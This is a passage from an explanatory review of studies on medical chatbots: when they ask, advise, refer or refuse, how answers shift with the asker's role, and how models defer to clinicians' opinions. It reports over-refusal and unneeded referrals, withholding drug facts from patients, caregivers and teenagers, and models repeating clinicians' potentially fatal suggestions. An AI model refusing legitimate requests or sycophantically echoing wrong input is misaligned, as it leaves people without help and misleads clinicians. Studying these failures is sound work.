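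OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also compares the company's models with physicians. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote replies to typical health conversations. A separate panel compared these with the models' replies, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, failed less often than the physicians to seek needed context, catch warning signs or recommend a needed referral. OpenAI does not give the rates and was testing its own product. Doctors also rarely write chat replies to strangers, so their usual consultations may well be better than these answers.

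HealthBench has two gaps as a test of how well a model chooses between answering, asking, referring and refusing. First, it scores a single reply, so a model can earn credit for asking a question without having to use the user's answer. Second, as Draelos and colleagues point out, it penalises only the harmful statements that physicians thought to list for that conversation, although advice can be bad in unlimited ways.

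### Advice before questions

Between September and December 2024, Draelos and colleagues typed 222 questions into the public websites of four chatbots: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3. The questions came from search-engine suggestions and were short, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Physicians judged each answer as a whole against what a board-certified specialist would write, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

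| Chatbot (2024 versions) | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 27.5% | not stated in the text |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's history. Almost none of the 888 answers included such questions, so the physicians recorded this fault only when it made the answer problematic. All four chatbots failed on bleeding in pregnancy, where the likely causes in the first weeks differ from those in the last months. Some answers about children recommended water without mentioning age, though water can be dangerous for young babies. Another answer treated a pregnant woman's back pain as sciatica, her own diagnosis, without mentioning that it could be early labour.

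Only one physician judged each question, and the study included no doctors' answers for comparison. The models are two years old, but in a small test from July 2026, newer ones also tended to advise before asking questions.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and become more worrying as the patient adds details. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They ran each case twice on each model, once with no system prompt and once with one that instructed the model to ask the most important questions first, correct unsafe plans, choose the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

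In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply without the system prompt gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With the system prompt, no first reply did this, and all 12 asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, up from 8.

One case opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the scripted version, the patient mentions this history later whether or not the model asks. Hua and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which another model played the patient and answered only what the tested model asked.

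In those runs, the diabetes came up before a scripted disclosure in one of three conversations without the system prompt and in none of three with it. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, every model recognised the danger and gave more urgent advice. The models evidently had the medical knowledge but did not ask for the information they needed to apply it.

The system prompt changed when the models asked questions but did not ensure that they asked the right one. According to the paper's summary, the prompt suggested asking about age, the location, severity and timing of symptoms, and danger signs. It did not mention existing illnesses or medicines, which may partly explain the result. In a second case, about a sore calf that could be a sign of a blood clot, the patient's recent long car ride came up in all six conversations.

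The patient's opening words also affected the models' responses. When the patient began with "chest hurt", all three models listed emergency signs and asked questions, even without the system prompt. An opening that sounds harmless may be the riskiest, because the patient has already offered an ordinary explanation and the model accepts it.

Six conversations about vomiting are not enough to estimate how often this happens, and none of the cases was harmless, so they can't be used to check whether the system prompt caused needless alarm. Hua and colleagues cite a larger randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, with results in the same direction. Models working alone identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

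### Deciding, asking or deferring on incomplete evidence

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, made models choose explicitly between diagnosing a patient, asking for one more finding and deferring to a clinician. They took 50 invented patients from DDXPlus, a public set of diagnostic cases, and showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and all of each patient's findings, making 200 situations. They did not tell the model whether any findings were missing, or how many.

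| Model | Decided | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

The three models did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 situations. Some of the difference may come from their settings, because GPT ran with reasoning switched off and the other two ran on their providers' defaults.

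Even when Qwen had every finding in the record, it asked for more information in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. This suggests that Qwen tends to ask whether or not findings are missing, though asking could be reasonable with a real patient, who would usually have more to tell.

Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In the 105 situations where it asked and a finding was available, they compared the finding it requested with one picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after the requested finding and 57.1% of the time after the random one. Its diagnoses were no more accurate, with 64.8% correct after the requested finding and 66.7% after the random one. The requested findings may have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis without improving its accuracy, though the difference in how often it made one could also be due to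 chance.

Finally, the researchers gave Qwen the same situations with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It made 137 diagnoses, of which 105 were right and 32 wrong. When it could also ask one question, it ended with 78 right and 30 wrong. The option to ask reduced the number of correct diagnoses by 27 and the number of wrong ones by only two.

Those totals combine opposite changes. With the full record, wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2, but in half of the full-record cases Qwen never reached a diagnosis because it had asked for a finding that did not exist. With part of the record missing, when asking a question should help, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28. In some cases, Qwen seems to have asked one question and then decided too soon.

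The study has no answer key for the best type of response, so it cannot show which model chose best. Qwen may have been right to defer in many of the situations where it would otherwise have given a correct diagnosis, because guessing from a quarter of the evidence is not good medicine, even when the guess is correct. The patients were also synthetic, and the models chose their questions from a list. The results do show that models differ greatly in which type of response they choose, and that letting a model ask questions does not by itself make it safer.

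### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, such as when a model will not discuss opioid doses with a palliative-care doctor. Two benchmarks test for it in health care. According to the summary in *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), CARES (2025) found that models both comply with harmful medical requests and refuse safe ones, and Health-ORSC-Bench (2026) extends the analysis to dual-use questions, whose answers could be used for good or harm. The CARES finding is more important for choosing a response, because when a model is both too permissive and too strict, making it stricter across the board would reduce one fault and worsen the other.

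Ashrafi and colleagues use the term more broadly. They study molecular tumour boards, meetings where specialists choose cancer treatments based on a tumour's genetic changes. They wrote 500 synthetic lung-cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment, and had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini label each proposal as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking information. "Partially supported" meant the drug matched the tumour but an oncologist should review the plan, for instance because the patient was very frail.

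Across eight combinations of model and prompt, the models failed to give this label in 83.3% to 100% of the 60 cases that warranted it. The paper calls this over-refusal, but many of the errors were approvals, so the fault is better described as answering yes or no when the models should have referred. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-4o labelled 29 of the 60 treatments as unsupported, which resembles a refusal, but it labelled the other 31 as supported, without the review that the patients needed.

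The models were also poor at detecting missing information. GPT-4o detected it in 12% of the relevant cases with a basic prompt and in 58% with the detailed one. The researchers' rule-based program detected it in 87%, and missed the "partially supported" label in only 6.7% of cases. But the program's rules and the test's answers came from the same team and evidence, which gave it a large advantage. The audit tested two 2024 models in mid-2026, and newer ones may do better.

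Two oncologists who independently labelled 50 of the cases disagreed about when information was insufficient. One matched the answer key every time. The other matched it in 34 cases, including only 1 of the 10 labelled in the key as missing information, and was often willing to judge a treatment on the genetic findings without knowing the patient's general fitness or earlier treatment. A hospital would have to decide whether those details are necessary before it could say whether a model asks too little.

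In other tests, models rarely refuse. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) took 203 questions about real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with something else, including toxic substances such as mustard gas. Nine older models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were then asked to report what the altered trials found. None refused on safety grounds, and they mostly accepted the results as given. The best response was to answer and point out that the evidence could not be right.

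These findings are compatible because the tests present danger in different ways. Over-refusal benchmarks use safe requests that look harmful, so a cautious model is likely to refuse them. In Mo and colleagues' test, the request was a routine summary of research, and the danger lay in the documents that came with it. The tumour-board audit required the model to choose a label, so it could not refuse in the ordinary sense. A refusal rate from one of these tests is a poor guide to refusal rates in the others or in a clinic.

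Developers are trying to reduce both unsafe answers and excessive caution. OpenAI reports, from its own measurements, that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless caveats. OpenAI built its safety tests from difficult conversations, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use.

A refusal can itself do harm. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support, 13 of whom had experienced a refusal, and 21 mental health professionals. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated examples of refusals 3.64 on average and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral 4. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so typical refusals may be better.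 The researchers concluded from 16 follow-up interviews that the effect of a refusal also depends on what the person expected, how the model words it and whether the model offers suitable help.

### A question about a dangerous dose

Suppose someone asks, "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" An overdose of this common painkiller, called acetaminophen in the United States, can destroy the liver. A person may feel fairly well for the first day while the damage develops, and the antidote works best when treatment starts early.

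| Who is asking | Best type of response | What the reply should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-centre nurse with a caller waiting | Answer | The toxic dose by body weight, and what changes it |
| Parent whose child has opened the bottle | Refer, then ask | Call a poison centre now; then the product, amount, time and child's weight |
| Unidentified user | Answer in part, and ask | The limit on the packet, what to do after an overdose, and whether anyone has taken too much |

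The nurse needs the figure and the details that change it, such as slow-release tablets, repeated doses and how long ago the patient took the drug. Advice to contact a poison centre would be pointless, and a refusal would send the nurse to a slower source while the caller waits.

Giving the parent the same figure could be dangerous. The parent may not know how many tablets were in the bottle, could get the child's weight wrong, and might decide to wait because the child seems well. The reply should begin by telling the parent to call a poison centre, or the emergency number if the child is drowsy or struggling to breathe. Questions come afterwards, to help the parent have the answers ready for the call. The model leaves out the threshold, even though it has no reason to distrust the parent, because someone trained should make that judgement.

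The unidentified user could be a person with a headache, a student, a parent who left out an important detail, or someone thinking about suicide. The model can safely explain that nobody should exceed the dose on the packet, that an overdose can injure the liver before any symptoms appear, and that anyone who has taken too much should call a poison centre immediately. It can then ask whether something has happened. It should not say how much would be fatal. A complete refusal would protect only against the possibility of suicide, and would do so poorly, because it would leave a person in crisis without help. It would also fail someone who had taken too much by accident.

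Anyone can claim to be a nurse, so the stated role is weak evidence unless the deploying organisation has confirmed it, for example in the system prompt of a tool that only poison-centre staff can open. Intent can be just as hard to judge from one message. OpenAI notes that in its hardest conversations about self-harm, the danger can typically be seen only in the conversation as a whole. The model therefore has to reconsider whether to answer, ask, refer or refuse after each new message. If the unidentified user next writes "my toddler got into the cupboard", the model should tell them to call a poison centre before asking anything else.

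## How answers change with the person asking

Chatbot users seldom state their role, and when they do, the model usually cannot check it. It has to judge the right level for its answer from clues in the message. A user's skill also affects the answer more directly, because the model bases its answer partly on what the user types, including any mistaken diagnosis.

### Clues to a user's role

The clearest clue to who is asking is an explicit claim, such as "I'm a 40-year-old pulmonologist". Vocabulary and tone also help. "Dyspnoea on exertion" suggests clinical training, while "out of breath on the stairs" could come from anyone. A frightened first-person message reads like a patient's, and a terse one about "a 62-year-old male" reads like a clinician's.

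A model normally predicts a suitable reply to the whole message without identifying the user as a separate step. In the text it learned from, frightened relatives and hospital doctors probably got different kinds of reply. The wording of a message can therefore change the answer even if the output never mentions a role, and the user can't see that this has happened.

As with the poison-centre nurse, a public chatbot has only the user's word for any of this. Roles also overlap. A pulmonologist who smokes is both doctor and patient, and a nurse with a sick child may write like a nurse but need the same help as any other parent.

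### Opioid questions from three roles

Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, measured how much clues about the person asking change an answer. Their method, CoRUS, starts from 10,017 posts on a Reddit forum for people trying to stop using opioids. They used these posts to profile three roles by what people in each want, how they write and what they have experienced. Patients write informally about their own withdrawal and cravings, caregivers write about a partner or child, and practitioners are more direct and technical.

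The researchers took 5,107 questions from the forum and used one model to remove personal details. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rewrote each question for each role, producing 15,321 questions. In the paper's opening example, two users ask how to manage withdrawal. One is on the third day of detox and keeps vomiting, and the other is a parent watching a son go through it. The questions convey the role through such details, without a label like "I am a patient".

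The five models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model. Automatic classifiers scored each reply for guidance (knowledge) and for empathy and reassurance (support), and a standard formula scored its readability. The table compares these replies with replies to the same questions asked without a role.

| Role implied by the question | Knowledge | Support | Readability | Share refused |
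|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | baseline | 8% |
| Patient | −15% | +15% | +27% to +43%, by model | 15% |
| Caregiver | −23% | +19% | +24% | 9% |
| Practitioner | no significant change | −9% | −15% | 5% |

Patients and caregivers got 19% less knowledge content and 17% more support than practitioners. For patients, the reduction in knowledge content ranged from 7% with Gemini to 23% with the smaller Llama, which also refused 38% of patients' questions. GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM rarely refused anyone.

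The five models answered the practitioners' questions in a drier, more technical style, even though Claude had written all of those questions. Anyone who can imitate a clinician's writing would presumably get the same kind of answer, and a clinician who writes casually might not.

### Good tailoring or withheld information?

There is a fair case for models adjusting their answers to the person asking, much as a good doctor adjusts to a patient's tone. Someone who has been vomiting for three days may not get through a page of pharmacology, and a short, kind answer in plain words may help more. Kaur and colleagues also found a modest correlation (0.3) between supportive wording in questions and supportive wording in replies.

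Plain language doesn't require leaving information out, and simplification can't fully explain the loss. Answers to caregivers lost more knowledge than answers to patients, even though their readability improved less. Kaur and colleagues point out that stigma already keeps many patients and caregivers away from professional advice. Unlike a practitioner, who can look up what the model omits, a parent may not realize that anything is missing.

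One way to tell tailoring from withholding is to ask whether the omitted fact would change what the person does. Tolerance to opioids falls soon after someone stops taking them, so a dose that was once routine can kill. The patient and the parent both need to know this. The parent has much less use for the details of adjusting a buprenorphine dose, which is the prescriber's job, so an answer to the parent that omits them is well tailored.

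CoRUS can't show which kind of fact the models dropped, because its score measures the amount of guidance and not its content or accuracy. It also covers only first replies, from models that are now old.

### Smoking advice for experts and teenagers

In a more recent audit, *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) looked for particular facts in six models' answers to questions about quitting smoking. They put the questions to the models in April and May 2026, each after a sentence or two about the person asking. The twelve invented users were aged 16, 21, 40 or 68 and presented themselves as novices, fairly well informed or experts. Each asked how to quit in general, with gummies, with a necklace (neither is an approved method) and while pregnant.

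With five repeats and a second round under a special system prompt, this produced 2,880 replies. A program searched each reply for seven kinds of fact: nicotine replacement, prescription drugs (varenicline and bupropion), behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, telephone quit-lines and stopping abruptly.

| Model | Facts for experts, compared with novices (of 7) | Drugs named to 16-year-olds | Drugs named to 40-year-olds | Drugs named to 16-year-olds, with the special prompt |
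|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.43 | 50% | 97% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.99 | 57% | 78% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.53 | 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.52 | 55% | 98% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.34 | 15% | 65% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.20 | 22% | 88% | 83% |

Experts got fewer facts than novices from every model except GPT-5.5. One of Claude Sonnet's replies to the pulmonologist who smokes focused on the shame that health workers feel about smoking and covered two of the seven kinds of fact. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that models may treat expertise as a sign that the user knows the basics. That would be a poor guide in this case, because a lung specialist surely knows that varenicline exists but may never have considered taking it.

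This looks like the reverse of the opioid result, in which practitioners lost nothing, but the two studies covered different situations. CoRUS's practitioners were mostly professionals asking about their work, while the audit's experts wanted to quit smoking themselves. The models seem to have given more weight to these patients' medical knowledge than to their need for help. The studies also measured different things, since a reply can contain plenty of guidance without any of the seven basics.

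The problem for novices was that all six models were more likely to send them to a doctor or another authority than they were to send experts. The researchers counted these referrals using a list of phrases such as "talk to your doctor". Gemini 2.5 Flash made them in 69% of its replies to novices and 26% of its replies to experts, and Claude Haiku did so in 61% and 9%.

The teenagers' results are harder to judge. US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents, so a model should not recommend them to a 16-year-old as it might to an adult. But in its guidance, the US Preventive Services Task Force says only that the evidence for treating this age group is insufficient, which is weaker than advising against treatment. Yousefi and colleagues cite a recent trial in which varenicline with counselling substantially raised the share of 16- to 25-year-olds who stopped vaping. Since teenagers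 can't ask about drugs they have never heard of, a good reply could name them and explain why a doctor would not normally start with them.

The scoring has limits here too, because the program counted a drug's name whether the reply recommended the drug or warned against it, and nobody checked the main scores by hand. The invented users also differed in more than age and expertise. The teenager had only just moved from vaping to cigarettes, while the 68-year-old had smoked for most of his life. The audit shows that the whole description changed the answer, but it doesn't show which part of the description did.

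### What a required minimum changed

For the second round, the researchers wrote a system prompt that set what they call a factual floor. It required every reply to cover, where relevant, nicotine replacement, both prescription drugs by name, withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks. It also forbade the model to omit drug names because a user seemed young, or to send users elsewhere instead of answering. Tone, vocabulary and examples could still vary. As an exception, the prompt told the model to recommend neither the drugs nor nicotine replacement to pregnant users.

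The age gap in how often the models named the drugs shrank by 25 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Referrals to an authority fell in all six models. Five models had a gap between experts and novices, and it narrowed in only three of them.

The total number of facts mentioned, excluding the pregnancy question, rose clearly in four models. Claude Sonnet went from 3.7 to 5.1 of the seven facts, and GPT-5.5 from 4.9 to 6.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and Grok, which started with the most, fell from 6.1 to 5.5. Part of Grok's decline was intended, because the prompt discouraged methods without good evidence and Grok mostly stopped mentioning quitting abruptly. But its replies also became half as long, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63%, although the prompt asked for those risks. A clinic that tested this prompt on one model could not assume it would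 work on another.

Grok's low figure for teenagers in the last column of the table is less worrying than it looks, because the column includes the pregnancy question, on which Grok almost entirely stopped naming the drugs. The other five models still named them to pregnant users, mostly as a warning, and a hand check of replies under the prompt found none that recommended any of the drugs.

Yousefi and colleagues conclude that a correct floor would take age into account, so that adults and minors get different guidance on the drugs. This seems right, but it makes the floor depend on the user's age, which the model can't verify and many users won't mention. A floor that is the same for everyone works even if the model is wrong about the user.

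### When the user brings a diagnosis

A clinician's message often contains an opinion as well as signs of the clinician's role. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how that opinion affects the model's answer. They used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen. Several models ran at more than one reasoning level, making 21 versions in all.

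Each model version listed possible diagnoses and next steps under three conditions, 20 times per case. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's next steps and list of diagnoses, including the correct one. In the third, it received the case with a clinician's list that omitted the correct diagnosis and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The system prompt told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

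With expert input, the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 model versions improved. The gain ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning to 44.2 for a version of Qwen3 without reasoning. With misleading input, the correct diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 versions and largest in GPT-4o, at 29.8 points.

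The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could gain 20 points just by copying it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning, so the two averages don't establish that sharing an opinion with a model is wise. The models certainly did some copying, since the share of runs that included at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20% to 54% once the model had seen them.

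The models also repeated bad advice. Clinicians graded the misleading next steps by potential harm. Of the steps that could have led to a death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning repeated 11%. When a model repeats a clinician's own idea, the reply looks like an independent analysis that reached the same conclusion.

Misleading input is not rare. Lopez and colleagues also examined 92 responses that real clinicians had written to six other cases. In 25 of the responses, the clinician had missed both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it.

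Longer reasoning made some models less susceptible to misleading input. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher settings. Qwen3's loss fell from 11.7 points to 3.9 with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, with no consistent benefit from more reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either setting tested.

A model that resists persuasion can also reject correct challenges. In a simulated argument, the researchers asked each model to commit to one diagnosis and then had a clinician challenge it. Longer reasoning made GPT-5 harder to persuade, whether or not the clinician was right. Without reasoning, it accepted 86% of correct challenges and 46% of well-made wrong ones. At its highest reasoning setting, it accepted 26% of the correct challenges and 6% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 100% and 97%, respectively.

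### Why deference suits skilled clinicians

The effect of these tendencies depends on who is arguing. Suppose that each model alone picks the correct diagnosis in 60% of cases, and that a clinician, whose mistakes are independent of the model's, then argues for their own diagnosis. One clinician is right 90% of the time and another 40%. The table applies the acceptance rates that Lopez and colleagues measured to these invented figures.

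| Model | Final accuracy with the stronger clinician | Final accuracy with the weaker clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the clinician | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 41% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 88% | 57% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69% | 62% |

Over 100 cases with the weaker clinician, GPT-5 at high reasoning goes from 60 correct answers to 62. In 36 of the 60 cases where the model is right at first, the clinician argues for a wrong answer, and the model switches to it in about two. In 16 of the 40 cases where the model is wrong at first, the clinician argues for the right answer, and the model switches to it in about four.

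A model that always defers ends up about as accurate as its user. For the stronger clinician, this is much better than the model's own 60%, and the plans and letters it drafts will more often follow from the right diagnosis. The weaker clinician, who most needs a second opinion, loses about a third of the correct answers the model would have given on its own.

Even the stronger clinician gains less than it appears from the table. They are right 90% of the time both before and after consulting GPT-4o. It would have agreed with nearly all of their mistakes too, so its agreement doesn't help them judge whether they are right.

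No row in the table is best for both clinicians, and the model lacks information about which one is asking. The same doctor can go from being the stronger clinician to the weaker one when a question falls outside their specialty. Shan Chen, who led a study of models' tendency to agree with users, says in Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, "It's very hard to align a model to every type of user."

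Lopez and colleagues found that putting a statement of doubt ("I am not confident in my reasoning") before the clinician's opinion partly solved the problem. Three models recovered the diagnoses they had missed because of misleading input, and they kept the benefit of expert input. A clinician who is confidently wrong is unlikely to type that statement, but software could add it to every message. The statement helped less with the most dangerous suggestions, many of which GPT-5 still repeated. Clinicians can also ask for the model's answer before giving their own opinion, so that their opinion doesn't influence its first answer.

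### Errors that compound

According to Seugling (2026) in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's and a chatbot's reasoning errors add up rather than cancel out.

The hope that a model will catch a doctor's mistakes depends on the two making mistakes independently. If a doctor and a model each miss the diagnosis in 20% of cases, and their misses are unrelated, both miss it in only 4%. If the model nearly always adopts the doctor's diagnosis, both miss it in close to 20%, and in those cases the model's agreement seems to confirm the doctor's wrong answer.

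A model also influences the doctor who uses it. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one of the two groups, the researchers had planted serious errors in its suggestions. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although the training should have prepared them to be sceptical.

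Together, the two experiments make the argument plausible. Lopez and colleagues show that mistakes can pass from clinician to model, and the trial shows that they can also pass the other way. Neither experiment followed a single mistake in both directions, so it is still unknown how much a real consultation would amplify one.

### Lay users in a randomised trial

People without medical training have less to contribute. The best-known test of how they fare is the Oxford trial that Hua and colleagues cite, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to choose a level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling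 an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet) or whatever they would normally use at home. Doctors had written the correct answers beforehand. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
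|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition only about a third of the time, and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases. The control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, chose the right level of care about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

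The table shows the first loss, between the full scenario and the conversation. Participants often left out information the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message described only part of the scenario, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms.

The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. A doctor given the same suggestions could have ruled some out.

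Some of the models' mistakes were not caused by missing facts. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another participant got the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the trial was in the UK.

Replacing the participants with simulated patients would have hidden much of this. Another model playing the patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and its results on each scenario were unrelated to the participants' results. A hospital that tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore badly misjudge how well the public will do with it.

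All three models are more than two years old, so the exact percentages no longer describe the models people use. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. OpenAI's own comparison with physicians suggests users might, but Hua and colleagues found that newer models still gave advice before asking questions.

Later work with trained users had different results. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. Medical training may have helped the students enter the right facts and judge the suggestions, but their cases and task also differed from those in Oxford. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*,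 a review of studies of clinicians, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even a clinician with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

None of this evidence overturns the Oxford result for the general public, because it doesn't repeat the experiment with lay people and current models. The closest attempt is a much larger trial in China, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It enrolled 6,360 people and compared DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

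## How recommendations respond to patients' details, values and new findings

Only some of the facts in a patient's medical record should affect the advice. A detail should change a recommendation if it changes the probability of disease, the benefit or harm of a treatment, or what the patient wants. Pregnancy can rule out a drug, poor kidney function can call for a lower dose, and a dread of side effects can raise the threshold for treatment. A new test result can make a disease more or less likely. A second paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of medical questions, gives an example about heparin, a drug that prevents clots. If the patient weighs 100 kilograms instead of 50, the right loading dose rises from 1,500 units to 3,000.

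Other details should make no difference, such as how dramatically a patient describes a pain, or a demographic label that has no bearing on the complaint. People can reasonably disagree about how much income and distance from care should matter. These usually reveal little about which illness a patient has, but they affect which plan the patient can follow. A model may recommend a specialist the patient can't reach if it ignores these details, or never mention the specialist if it gives them too much weight.

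Studies of all three groups of details have found that models sometimes don't change their answer when they should (under-response) and sometimes change it for no good reason (over-response).

### Triage advice on reworded cases

*Sense and Sensitivity*, a triage benchmark from September 2026, compares five models with ten physicians. Its 1,954 cases come from Reddit health posts, cancer patients' messages, exam questions and short clinical scenarios. For each case, the model or physician answers three yes-or-no questions: can the patient manage at home, should a clinician see the patient in person, and does the patient need a test, referral or other medical resource? Three physicians read each version of 671 cases, and the correct answer is their majority verdict on the original version. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

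GPT-4o wrote up to four new versions of each case. One swapped the patient's gender and another removed it. For messages written in a patient's voice, a third added emphasis ("really", "very") and a fourth added doubt ("maybe", "I think"). The researchers excluded cases containing terms such as "pregnant" or "prostate" from the gender rewrites.

| Rater | Accuracy on original cases | Balanced accuracy | Change after rewriting, where the physicians' verdict held |
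|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 89.0% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 90.0% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 87.9% | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 70.7% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 73.6% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 66.4% | −1.3 points |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no, so guessing scores 50%. It matters here because a model that always gave the more common answer would be right about 84% to 86% of the time. Llama's accuracy looks close to the physicians', but its balanced accuracy shows that it often missed the less common answer.

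The comparison also favours the physicians. Each physician's own vote counts towards the majority on the original cases, and the last column includes only cases where that majority stayed the same, so the method itself produces much of their consistency. Across all the cases, the gender rewrites lowered the physicians' accuracy by about 2 points on average, much the same as Llama's. GPT-4o and MedGemma lost just over 3 points, Qwen about 10 and DeepSeek 15. Changes in tone revealed more of a weakness in the better models. Even where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded unsure.

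The benchmark separates errors that harm patients, chiefly by missing care they need, from errors that overburden services with unnecessary visits and tests. It shows both rates in a chart but doesn't give the figures. The physicians did well on both. Most of the models overburdened services more than the physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. Compared with several other models' advice on managing at home, Qwen's overburdened services less but caused much more harm after some rewrites. DeepSeek's advice on visits and tests often did badly on both measures.

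Two of the cases with added doubt show why a general instruction to be more cautious would not solve this. One person had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and the physicians saw no need for a test in either version of the message. All five models agreed with the physicians at first, but recommended a test once the message contained "might" and "possibly". The other person, a cancer patient, had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. The physicians wanted a visit and further investigation in both versions, but four of the five models recommended neither once the doubt was added.

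On the benchmark, MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men at judging whether a visit was necessary, probably because the women's cases were harder for reasons other than the gender label. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model was still 5.5 points less accurate for the patients who had originally been women. If the label were the main cause, the gap should have reversed.

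### Positively and negatively framed questions

The rewritten swallowing message asked whether the pain was "likely" a side effect, which hints at the answer the patient expects. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such hints when a model is given the evidence. They took treatments from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools clinical trial results, and wrote pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both questions in a pair from the same trial summaries. The full set contained 6,614 pairs.

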